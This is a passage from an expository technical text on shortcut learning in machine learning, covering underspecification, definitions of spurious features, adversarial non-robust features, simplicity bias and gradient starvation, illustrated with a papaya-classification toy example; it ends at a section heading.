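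In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues start from the whole training procedure instead of a single rule. They consider the set of models that a procedure could return with nearly the lowest possible risk. For some small tolerance ε, this set is

$$F^* = \{f \in F : L_D(f) \le \min_{g \in F} L_D(g) + \varepsilon\}$$

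where *F* is the model class. Underspecification is the case in which one training procedure can return many models with equal i.i.d. scores that behave differently elsewhere. In the toy example, the location, area and shape rules all have zero risk, so all three belong to *F*\*. If the procedure takes account only of i.i.d. performance, something else determines which of them it returns, such as the random numbers used as starting weights.

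D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural conflict, in which the best possible i.i.d. score requires using a spurious feature. Their example is a network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs and relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, and they may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show. A model with the best possible i.i.d. score would therefore have to use the ink. But in a clinic where the model helps make the diagnosis, nobody would have drawn the marks yet.

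With underspecification, at least one rule with the best i.i.d. score also behaves as intended, so developers can look for it without giving up i.i.d. accuracy. If the problem is structural conflict, they have to accept a lower i.i.d. score to get the intended behaviour.

D'Amour and colleagues argue that structural conflict would give identically trained models the same defects, but their own retrained models differed from one another on OOD tests. Finding the same defects in every model would not prove that there is a conflict, because several rules can perform equally well on the i.i.d. test while the training procedure's inductive bias leads every run to the same one.

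### Core and spurious features

Conflicts and ties also need different definitions of a spurious feature. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split a model's input *z* into two parts and define them by conditional independence. The first part is the core feature and the second the spurious feature if

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{D} y \mid z_{\text{core}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{D'} y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

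where *D* is the training distribution, *D′* is the distribution in use, *y* is the label, and ⊥ means "is independent of". To someone who already knows the core feature, the spurious feature gives more information about the label in the training data, but none once the model is in use. Surgical ink fits this definition. In the training photographs, it adds to what the lesion shows, because it records the doctor's judgement. In use, it is absent.

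The toy example does not fit this definition of a spurious feature. Shape alone determines whether an object is a star or a moon, so location adds no information once the shape is known, even in the training images. Location does not meet the first condition, so it does not count as spurious, although the network relied on it and failed as a result. The definition covers structural conflict but excludes ties in which the core feature is already sufficient.

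A broader definition calls a feature core if it bears on the intended task, and spurious if it predicts the label only under the conditions in which the training data were collected. Ink, location and crate colour are all spurious by this definition. It is less exact, because someone has to decide which features bear on the task.

Other formal definitions require the same decision. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, and a spurious correlation as an association between such an attribute and the label. But an attribute associated with the label in a dataset does help predict the label there, so the definition is consistent only if "non-predictive" refers to the task and "association" refers to the dataset.

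### Where the classes do not nest

Geirhos and colleagues' four classes of solution are nested only if the intended solution also passes every easier test. Wrong labels can make it fail one. In the earlier example of 100 papayas with ten wrong labels, a rule based on softness is right about every new fruit but matches only 90 of the training labels. Allowing a little training error solves this problem.

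Structural conflict is harder to accommodate. A diagnostic rule that ignores ink has a lower i.i.d. score than the best rule that uses ink. A team that compares the two on an i.i.d. test will choose the shortcut, and a larger test set will make the team more confident in that choice. If the pass mark is above the intended solution's score, the intended solution falls outside the class of solutions that pass the i.i.d. test, although that class is supposed to contain it.

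Tanaka and colleagues found such a reversal in models that predict how often one optimisation algorithm will beat another on a numerical problem. Both algorithms in their main experiment search by comparing the values of candidate solutions, so they respond only to the order of those values. Stretching the scale of the values without changing their order therefore changes neither the searches nor the correct prediction.

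Their model with all 59 features of the problem had an *R*² (1 is perfect prediction) of 0.85 on the original test problems but 0.23 on the stretched versions. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot change scored 0.45 on both. When they computed the features from the ranks of the values instead, the score was 0.66 on both. Selecting by i.i.d. test score would mean choosing the first model, which did worst on the stretched problems. The conflict may be avoidable, because a better rule based only on order might also reach 0.85.

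The definitions of "shortcut" and "intended solution" still work when the classes of solutions are not nested, as long as a solution can do well on an i.i.d. test without doing best. The nested diagram is accurate when a shortcut and the intended solution tie on that test, but when i.i.d. performance conflicts with intended behaviour, the two have to be measured separately.

### Who decides what is intended

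One objection is that "intended" describes people's wishes rather than the model. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

Bell and Wang (2024) give evidence for the objection in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. They read 287 machine learning papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. In 44% of the papers, researchers did so because the correlation did not hold on unseen data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it could cause harm (28%), and that a person would not use it (18%). Some papers gave several reasons. Only 4% defined a spurious correlation as one that is not causal, which is the definition in statistics. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and more often reflects what developers or users want.

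One of their examples is an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a fish. The dataset labels the photograph "tench", the name of the fish, and has no label for anglers. Researchers who study spurious features would usually count everything except the fish as irrelevant, but the photographer probably intended the angler to be the main subject.

These reasons can also lead to different verdicts. Geirhos and colleagues criticise classifiers for ignoring shape, because people recognise objects by shape. They add that matching human decisions is not always the aim, because in medicine developers may want a system that does better than people. A medical feature that no doctor uses might be relevant even though relying on it is not human-like.

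Deciding what a model is intended to do is therefore partly a value judgement, but whether the model does it can still be a matter of fact. D'Amour and colleagues use the idea of a contract, an explicit statement of how a model should behave, and a test could show that a model breaks it. One contract for the skin classifier might say that adding or removing ink must not change the diagnosis. Two people can disagree about whether this contract is good and still agree that a particular model breaks it.

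A stress test checks one required behaviour that an i.i.d. test does not check. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds:

- A stratified test divides an ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares the scores.
- A shifted test measures average performance on a new distribution, such as blurred images or images from a different instrument.
- A contrastive test changes one thing about each input and checks whether the output changes as it should.

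A contrastive test for the toy example would put the same star in all four corners and require the same answer each time. A network using the location rule would classify it as a star in two corners and a moon in the other two. The test applies to any network, regardless of what its designers say it has learned.

Contracts cannot remove the objection entirely. Geirhos and colleagues point out that for complex problems it is mostly impossible to write down the intended solution, which is why people use machine learning. A contract covers only the behaviours somebody thought of. A model that passes has none of the shortcuts the tests would expose, but it may have others. Bell and Wang mention a proposal that developers and intended users should both define stress tests, which at least makes it less likely that the tests miss a shortcut because of one group's blind spots.

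### Unintended features that really predict

The word "spurious" suggests that a feature only seems informative. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues challenged this view by studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The alterations are very small, and people usually cannot see them. A common explanation had been that networks respond to chance patterns in their training data, which would make adversarial examples a symptom of ordinary overfitting.

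Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to each input, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ from a set Δ(*x*) of permitted small changes:

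$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both reduce error on the training distribution.

To find out whether non-robust features are informative on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels would all look wrong to people. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a target class at random, altered the image imperceptibly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "ship". They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary test images with correct labels.

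| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the third row, all images of a given class received the same wrong label. For example, every dog might be labelled a ship. A network that relied on visible features would have learned to call dogs ships and would have got almost every ordinary image wrong. The trained network still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

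The training set in the second row would look as mislabelled to a person as the randomly labelled data of Zhang and colleagues. Networks trained on those random labels scored at chance on the CIFAR-10 test set, but networks trained on the altered images scored 63.3%. Overfitting to a finite sample cannot explain this score. The imperceptible alterations must have carried information that also occurs in ordinary images.

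Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist small changes to its inputs. Networks trained on this set in the ordinary way had good accuracy and were also fairly resistant to such changes. This suggests that both the data and the training method contribute to networks' vulnerability.

Ilyas and colleagues report a finding by Gabriel Goh that a small part of the accuracy in the random-target experiment can come from robust features that leak into the altered images. They also accept that some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, and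 proposes a stricter test in which a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. These objections do not overturn the basic finding that image datasets contain predictive patterns that people do not perceive.

Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon, because people choose which changes count as small. A rule is a shortcut if it fails on other data that matter to the network's designers, even if the feature it uses is informative. Crate colour, for example, predicted taste perfectly at the first stall. Some object to the word "shortcut" because the network used real information and did what its training rewarded, which is true but consistent with this definition.

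Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the choice between signal and noise leaves out a third possibility, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph gives real information about where the light came from, but its shape depends on the lens as well as the scene. Whether it counts as an artefact depends on the picture's purpose. Most photographers try to avoid lens flares, but J. J. Abrams wanted them in his *Star Trek* film.

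Buckner also warns against dismissing a feature because people cannot perceive it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniform to most people, and those contrasts may matter when the birds choose mates. Similarly, a network that predicts how proteins fold may use patterns that people cannot grasp but that are real properties of proteins.

He connects this problem to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every green emerald observed so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Similarly, the star-and-moon images fit the shape rule and the location rule equally well. W. V. Quine answered Goodman that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that tends to be useful. A neural network does not have that history, so there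 is no reason to expect it to prefer the same rules as people.

One of two ways Buckner suggests to identify artefacts is to train many different kinds of model on the same data and see whether they all find the same feature. This would reveal quirks of a single architecture, but it would not help with crate colour, which any capable method could find in photographs from the first stall. The test also calls for caution because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues suggest this happens because different networks learn the same non-robust features.

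The other suggestion is to intervene on the feature and see whether the outcome changes. Moving a hard papaya to a blue crate does not make it tasty, so crate colour fails this test. Buckner acknowledges that the test may be too strict for some sciences. Bell and Wang illustrate why with the brightness of the night sky, which can help predict the tides but does not cause them, since both depend on the phase of the moon. The correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, but it is likely to be stable and could be adequate for someone who only wants a forecast.

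### Distribution shift as a rival name

Distribution shift is the existing term in machine learning for a difference between the training data and later data. One could argue that it covers all these failures and that "shortcut" only adds a value judgement.

Distribution shift is a change in the data, whereas a shortcut is a property of a decision rule. In the toy example, the same shift to random locations reduces the location rule's accuracy from 100% to 50% but leaves the shape rule's at 100%. The shift is needed to explain the drop, but it can't explain why only the location rule loses accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues make the same argument about trained networks. If models from one training procedure have equal i.i.d. scores but perform differently on the same shifted data, the explanation must include some difference between the models.

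Some failures are better described as distribution shift than as shortcut learning. If a new camera takes photographs so blurred that nobody can tell stars from moons, no rule will do well on them. If a papaya seller changes the standard for "tasty" without telling anyone, even a perfect model of the old standard will make mistakes. In neither case did the network miss a better rule it could have learned. The definition by Wen and colleagues allows for this, since a shortcut has to do much worse on *D′* than the intended solution. Before attributing a failure to a shortcut, a researcher should therefore have some evidence that a better rule was available, such as the performance of people or another model on the same inputs.

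### Which data are relevant

The definition of a shortcut would be useless without the word "relevant" before "OOD tests", because no model can generalise to every distribution. In a distribution where every star is labelled "moon", the shape rule would misclassify every star. If that distribution counted, shape would be a spurious feature too. Bell and Wang observe that researchers who want a model to generalise to other distributions rarely say which ones. Phrases such as "natural distribution shifts" are too vague, because photographs from another city or another continent could both qualify and give different results.

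Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good OOD test: it must involve a clear shift from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be difficult for most current models. The second condition rules out testing an object classifier on white noise, which has no correct answer. The third is sensible for directing research towards unsolved problems, but choosing tests because models do badly on them makes the results a poor guide to how often models fail in practice.

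The remedy is to state the range of relevant data in advance. Suppose the designers name a set 𝒬 of distributions on which the model has to work. A rule *h* then meets the requirement if

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} L_Q(h) \le \varepsilon$$

for some acceptable error ε. A shortcut has a low error on the training distribution but a much higher one on at least one *Q* in the set, where a better rule was available. The choice of 𝒬 depends on the task. If a model's job is to describe what any computer program does, a developer could train it on programs in Python and test it on programs in Java. If its job is only to describe Python programs, failure on Java is irrelevant, and a better test would use Python code written in an unfamiliar style for a different purpose.

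Once the designers name a distribution *Q*, the Hoeffding guarantee holds for a test on fresh examples from *Q*, but it does not cover any other distribution in the set.

Some people would rather keep the word "overfitting" and say what a model has overfitted to. Traditional overfitting is overfitting to a sample. A model that does well on the whole training distribution but fails elsewhere within its task has overfitted to that distribution. The difference between a model's error on *Q* and its training error splits exactly into these two parts:

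$$L_Q(h) - L_S(h) = \underbrace{[L_D(h) - L_S(h)]}_{\text{sample}} + \underbrace{[L_Q(h) - L_D(h)]}_{\text{distribution}}$$

The first bracket is the generalisation gap. For the lookup table with "yes" and "no" labels, the gap is 50 percentage points and the second bracket is zero, because the program tosses a coin for every new input, wherever it comes from. For the crate rule, tested at a stall where all the crates are blue and half the fruit is tasty, the first bracket is zero and the second is 50 percentage points.

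This wording shows why more data from the same source can fix one kind of overfitting but not the other. However, the second bracket also grows when the new data are simply harder. If photographs from the second stall are out of focus, the error of the intended solution will rise too. Measuring overfitting to a distribution would require subtracting that rise, but the intended solution is usually not available to test.

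Repeated tuning biases the score on an OOD test set just as it does on an ordinary one, so developers would need several OOD test sets and would have to use each sparingly.

Whether the crate rule is a shortcut also depends on the range. A buyer who will only shop at the first stall, and has good reason to believe the seller will keep sorting the fruit by crate, can use the rule safely. For that buyer, the second stall is not a relevant test, so the crate rule is not a shortcut.

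## Theory: why training can prefer an unintended solution

The papaya stalls can illustrate several reasons why training might return the crate rule. Suppose half of all papayas are tasty, and a model sees two cues for each fruit: softness, the core cue, and crate colour, the spurious one. Soft fruit and blue crates point to "tasty", while hard fruit and green crates point to "not tasty". The cues are independent given the label, so among tasty fruit, soft and hard ones are equally likely to be in blue crates, and the same is true among fruit that isn't tasty. All the training data come from the first stall. At the second stall, softness is as reliable as before, but crate colour matches the label only half the time.

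| Case | Softness right in training | Crate colour right in training | Softness rule: first stall, second stall | Crate rule: first stall, second stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conflict | 90% | 95% | 90%, 90% | 95%, 50% |
| 2. Tie | 100% | 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 50% |
| 3. Harder core cue | 100% | 95% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 50% |

### Conflict: the shortcut scores higher

In the first case, 90% of tasty papayas are soft and 10% of the others are, so a soft fruit has nine times the odds of being tasty that it had before anyone touched it. A blue crate multiplies the odds by 19, because 95% of tasty papayas are in blue crates and 5% of the others are. Since the cues are independent given the label, the two factors multiply and their logarithms add. Let *c* be +1 for a soft fruit and −1 for a hard one, and let *s* be +1 for a blue crate and −1 for a green one. Then

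$$\ln\frac{P(\text{tasty}\mid c,s)}{P(\text{not tasty}\mid c,s)} = c\ln 9 + s\ln 19 \approx 2.20\,c + 2.94\,s$$

The second term is always larger, so the sum has the same sign as *s*. A model that had learned the training distribution exactly would therefore classify every fruit by crate colour. When softness points to the other answer, the model's confidence drops from about 99% to 68%, but its answer stays the same. It scores 95% at the first stall and 50% at the second, while a model that used only softness would score 90% at both.

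More data of the same kind makes the wrong choice more likely. In about one in ten samples of 100 papayas, softness does at least as well as crate colour by chance, but this almost never happens in samples of 10,000.

Better measurements can help even when more examples can't. Suppose the model also gets the fruit's smell, which is right 90% of the time and independent of the other cues given the label. When softness and smell agree, they contribute 4.39 to the log-odds, which outweighs the crate colour's contribution. The best rule therefore uses crate colour only when softness and smell disagree. It is right 98.1% of the time at the first stall and 90% at the second, where no rule based on softness and smell alone does better.

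### Tie: four rules with a perfect score

If both cues are always right at the first stall, every training papaya is either soft and in a blue crate or hard and in a green one. A rule can label the two missing combinations, soft in green and hard in blue, in four ways, so four rules fit the data perfectly. At the second stall, the softness rule scores 100%, the crate rule scores 50%, and the rules "tasty if soft and blue" and "tasty if soft or blue" each score 75%. All four would still have a perfect i.i.d. score after ten million more papayas from the first stall.

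D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology in which even an exactly correct model can forecast badly, because different parameter values fit the early data equally well. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for *D* days on average. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2 days. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and less than 5% in the second. Epidemiologists choose between such values using outside evidence, such as data on how long patients remain infectious.

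When several solutions fit the training data equally well, the training algorithm's inductive bias determines which one it finds, and that bias can depend on details that nobody chose for that purpose. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which shrinks towards zero as the model grows more confident in the right answer. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that, for a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent on this loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

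The choice of units can determine which rule training finds. Suppose we code softness as ±1 and crate colour as ±*B*. The maximum-margin weights are then in the ratio 1 to *B*, and the score of a soft fruit in a green crate has the sign of 1 − *B*². The classifier therefore goes by crate colour if *B* is 2 and by softness if *B* is ½.

### A shortcut with memorised exceptions

In the third case, softness is a perfect cue, but the network has to infer it from skin texture in a photograph, while the colour of the crate is easy to see. Crate colour points to the wrong label in about 50 of 1,000 training photographs. A large network can learn the crate rule and memorise those 50.

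The network's scores would look like mild traditional overfitting. Training accuracy is 100%, i.i.d. test accuracy is 95%, and the five-point gap equals the average memorisation value, as Feldman's equality requires. A network that had learned softness perfectly from data with 5% of the labels wrong would produce the same three numbers. We could tell the two networks apart only by testing them on the second stall.

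Checking training accuracy group by group doesn't expose the shortcut, because the network correctly classifies every soft fruit in a green crate in the training set. Once memorised, these exceptions also stop pushing the weights towards a better rule. A network too small to memorise them would have a 5% training error until it learned to use softness.

Here the i.i.d. test set contains evidence that the network relies on crate colour, which it would not in a tie. About 500 of 10,000 fresh photographs are exceptions, and the network gets nearly all of them wrong. To find this out, someone has to suspect crate colour and score those 500 separately.

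### Larger models that do worse on the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found this pattern in two image datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond hair from other hair, and very few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The researchers focused on worst-group error, the error rate for the combination of label and spurious attribute that the model handles worst. During training, they gave examples from rare groups extra weight so that every group counted equally.

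On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training set and 25.6% on the test set. Larger networks reached zero training error and a lower average test error, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, a model too small to fit the training set had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while the lowest among models that fitted it exactly was 42.4%.

Without the extra weight on rare groups, worst-group error was high at every model size, so these figures do not show that size creates the shortcut. Larger models lost the benefit of the weighting because a model that can fit every example ends up with the same maximum-margin solution whatever the weights.

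Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models have an inductive bias towards memorising as few examples as possible. The minimum-norm arithmetic for papayas with serial numbers shows how this could work. For 1,000 papayas from the conflict case, an exact fit based on crate colour must store 50 exceptions in the serial numbers and has a squared norm of 191, while one based on softness must store 100 and has a squared norm of 361. The exact fit with the smallest norm uses both cues, with a weight of 0.67 on crate colour and 0.32 on softness, so crate colour outweighs softness whenever they disagree.

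Their theorem covers linear classifiers with one noisy core feature, one nearly noiseless spurious feature and a very large number of pure noise features, which act as the serial numbers. If there are at least 100 exceptions and they make up at most one example in 2,001, worst-group error is at least two thirds with high probability. Without the noise features, and with unlimited data, a reweighted classifier can have a worst-group error below a quarter. The explanation also predicts that discarding majority examples should help, because a classifier that relies on the core feature then has less to memorise. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%.

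Real photographs have no separate list of noise features, and exceptions in both datasets were more common than the theorem requires. The argument also depends on a noisy core cue. If softness were always right and available as a plain input, an exact fit based on it would have a squared norm of about 1, and a preference for small weights would favour the intended rule. The weight needed to memorise examples therefore can't alone explain why a network would ignore a perfect cue. The remaining explanations concern which cues a network learns first.

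### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-based training to find simple rules even when more complex ones are available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines the complexity of a cue as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. If positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative examples on the other, one piece is enough. In a "slab" cue, the two labels alternate in strips along a line, so a cue with seven strips needs six pieces.

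One of Shah and colleagues' synthetic datasets closely matches the case of the harder core cue. It has a simple cue that is right 95% of the time and several seven-strip cues that are always right. Small fully connected networks reached 98.4–99.9% training accuracy and 94.0–94.9% test accuracy. When the researchers randomised the simple cue, accuracy fell to about 50%. When they removed it from the data, networks of the same sizes learned the harder cues from the same number of examples and scored 100% on the test set. The simple cue had therefore stopped the networks from learning better cues that they had the ability and data to learn. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

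They also tested real images in which either of two cues was enough to classify almost every input. Each input had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks scored 100% by using only the digit, and randomising the vehicles had no effect on their outputs. One of these networks reached 95.4% when classifying the vehicles alone.

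The accompanying theorem covers a case where a simple cue and a three-strip cue predict the label equally well and all the other inputs are noise. The network has one hidden layer, only that layer's weights are trained, and the loss is exactly zero once an example is safely on the correct side of the decision boundary. After a constant number of large training steps, the network has a very low i.i.d. error, and its weights on the simple cue are larger than those on the three-strip cue by a factor of roughly √*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. The weights on the three-strip cue have hardly moved from their random starting values.

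Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, instead call a network simple if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space. They prove that when a straight boundary can separate the data, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on a single direction, however many complex features are also available. Models they trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a dataset of ordinary photographs, also depended on few directions.

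Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are simple in practice, but none of this proves it. The hypothesis is plausible for ink marks and crate colours. When the core feature is simpler, the same simplicity bias leads to the intended solution.

### Gradient starvation

An easy cue can also remove the training signal that a network needs to learn a harder one. With the logistic loss, each example pushes on the weights with a strength of

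$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where *m* is the margin, the network's score for the correct label. The push is 0.5 at the start of training, when *m* is 0, and only 0.018 once *m* reaches 4.

Suppose a network in the third case has learned the crate rule, with margins of 4 on the 950 ordinary papayas and −4 on the 50 exceptions. The average push towards learning softness has fallen from 0.5 to 0.066, and about three quarters of what is left comes from the exceptions. If the network then memorises the exceptions one at a time, it removes most of that remaining push, which drops to 0.018.

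The name for this effect comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features depriving rarer ones of gradient. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general account. By its definition, feature *i* starves feature *j* if making *i* stronger weakens the trained network's response to *j*:

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* in the training data, and *z*\*ⱼ is the network's response to feature *j* at the end of training. The main theorem shows that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one if their learning is coupled. It applies to two labels, two features and networks so wide that their output is effectively a linear function of the weights. Unlike ordinary deep networks, such networks do not learn new internal features.

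The same paper includes a small demonstration without the linear assumption. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two interlocking groups of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network ignored the vertical coordinate and learned a nearly straight boundary very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser made no difference, but penalising large outputs instead of large weights restored the curve. This penalty prevents the network from becoming very confident based on one feature alone, so the examples continue to contribute to learning the other.

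Starvation is not always harmful. If the dominant feature stays reliable, ignoring weaker ones can prevent overfitting to noise, as *Gradient Starvation* acknowledges.

The training objective matters to this account because a classifier only has to predict the label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, instead trained models to generate the inputs that go with each label, and classified a new input by choosing the label that made it most probable. Such a model has to account for the bird as well as the background. On Waterbirds, i.i.d. accuracy rose from 88.8% to 96.8%, and worst-group accuracy from 32.2% to 79.4%. On a dataset of online comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but i.i.d. accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. The generative models also had different architectures from the classifiers, so the objective may not explain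 the whole difference.

### Failures on easy tasks

Adding exceptions to the training set should lead the classifier to learn the intended rule, at least in the linear model where the choice of units decided the tie. If the training set includes a few soft papayas in green crates and a few hard ones in blue crates, the maximum-margin classifier puts no weight on crate colour, whatever *B* is. Softness alone separates all the fruit, and any weight on crate colour would lower the scores of the exceptions.

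Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers fail even on tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core features determine the label and have the same distribution in training and test data. The spurious cue is a separate input that takes two values in training and is independent of the core features given the label. In one task, a linear classifier had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with an extra input for background colour. As they raised the correlation between colour and label in training, the maximum-margin classifier did steadily worse on test data in which colour was always paired with the wrong label.

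They traced the failures to two kinds of skew. The geometric skew arises because separating many varied images by shape takes larger weights than separating a few. A model that uses colour to help separate the majority has to rely on shape alone only for the exceptions, so its total weight is smaller. The four groups of papayas have no such skew, because all soft fruits look identical to the model.

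The statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. With crate colour coded as ±2 and right 95% of the time, its contribution to the score initially grows 3.6 times as fast as that of softness under gradient descent, so a model stopped early classifies by crate colour. Later, the exceptions hold the contribution of crate colour near ½ ln 19, or 1.47, while that of softness keeps growing and overtakes it. That growth is very slow. Vardi puts the distance from the maximum-margin classifier after *T* steps on the order of 1/ln *T*, so halving the distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

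Nagarajan and colleagues prove that linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious cue in these easy tasks if both skews are absent. They saw effects of both skews in deep networks trained on altered digits and CIFAR-10 images, but their theorems cover only linear classifiers. Vardi notes that weaker margin results exist for some nonlinear networks, but that nobody has a good understanding of the bias of architectures such as ResNets, which have connections that skip layers and are often used to classify images.

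### A proof for a network that learns features

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (June 2026) proved a result for a two-layer nonlinear network with both layers trained at once. Each input is a list of *d* values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the exclusive or (XOR) function. Neither value alone predicts the label. The third value equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining values are noise. XOR plays the role of softness in the earlier example, as the harder core cue, and the third value plays the role of crate colour.

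The network has two layers and trains by SGD on the logistic loss. After about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious value, its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions as *d* grows. The proof follows the weights through training:

- In a very short opening phase, the weights on the spurious value line up with the output weights, so that they reinforce each other.
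- The weights on the spurious value then grow exponentially. Those for XOR also grow exponentially, but from a starting push smaller by a factor of about √*d*.
- For most of training, ordinary examples have large margins and contribute little. Growth of the spurious weights slows down, and growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

The last phase is gradient starvation, this time in a network that learns its own features. Each training step uses fresh examples, so the network cannot memorise exceptions. Training can therefore favour a shortcut even without memorisation.

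The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/ln *d*, so exceptions must become vanishingly rare as inputs get longer. When LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with 100 values per input, XOR stayed suppressed with 10% exceptions. With a larger share of exceptions, XOR emerged and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. In one run, XOR emerged after about 500 steps. The spurious feature survived in a separate set of units.

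They explain the change with a simplified calculation for a single unit. The margin from the spurious value stops growing when it reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ). With 5% exceptions that is ln 19, exactly the log-odds that the spurious cue justifies. The XOR component then grows at a rate of

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.014 when 0.1% are, which is about twenty times slower. In this simplified model, training learns the shortcut first and reaches the intended rule only if it runs long enough. The calculation ignores interactions between units, and LaBonte and Muthukumar leave open a full proof for a fixed share of exceptions.

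### Equal scores with different weaknesses

Simplicity bias and gradient starvation push every training run towards the same shortcut, but random choices can give each run a different weakness. D'Amour and colleagues analysed this in a random-feature model, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. They trained only the second layer, using the minimum-norm solution when there were more hidden units than examples. The true outputs were a linear function of the inputs.

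When the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units all grow without limit in fixed proportions, two networks with separately drawn first layers have the same i.i.d. error. But for either network, there is a small constant shift that roughly triples its error when added to every test input and barely affects the other network's error. Simulations with 80 input dimensions agreed with the theoretical formulas.

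The model has no spurious cue and learns no features, so it cannot explain why a network would rely on crate colour rather than softness. It does prove that two networks with equal i.i.d. scores can have very different errors on shifted data, even when they share an architecture, training examples and learning method. The shift is a worst case that can only be constructed by using one network's random weights, and an ordinary change of conditions might produce a much smaller difference between the two networks' errors.

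## Experiments that plant, separate and rebalance cues

The theory covers linear classifiers, small networks and very wide ones. For the large networks used in practice, experiments in which researchers control the cues provide better evidence. In some, researchers put two cues in conflict or remove one, and measure how the network's predictions change. In others, they change the balance of the training data or the objective, and test whether the network learns a better rule. If shortcuts depend on which solution training selects, changing the balance or the objective should help where more data of the same kind would not.

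### Cats with elephant skin

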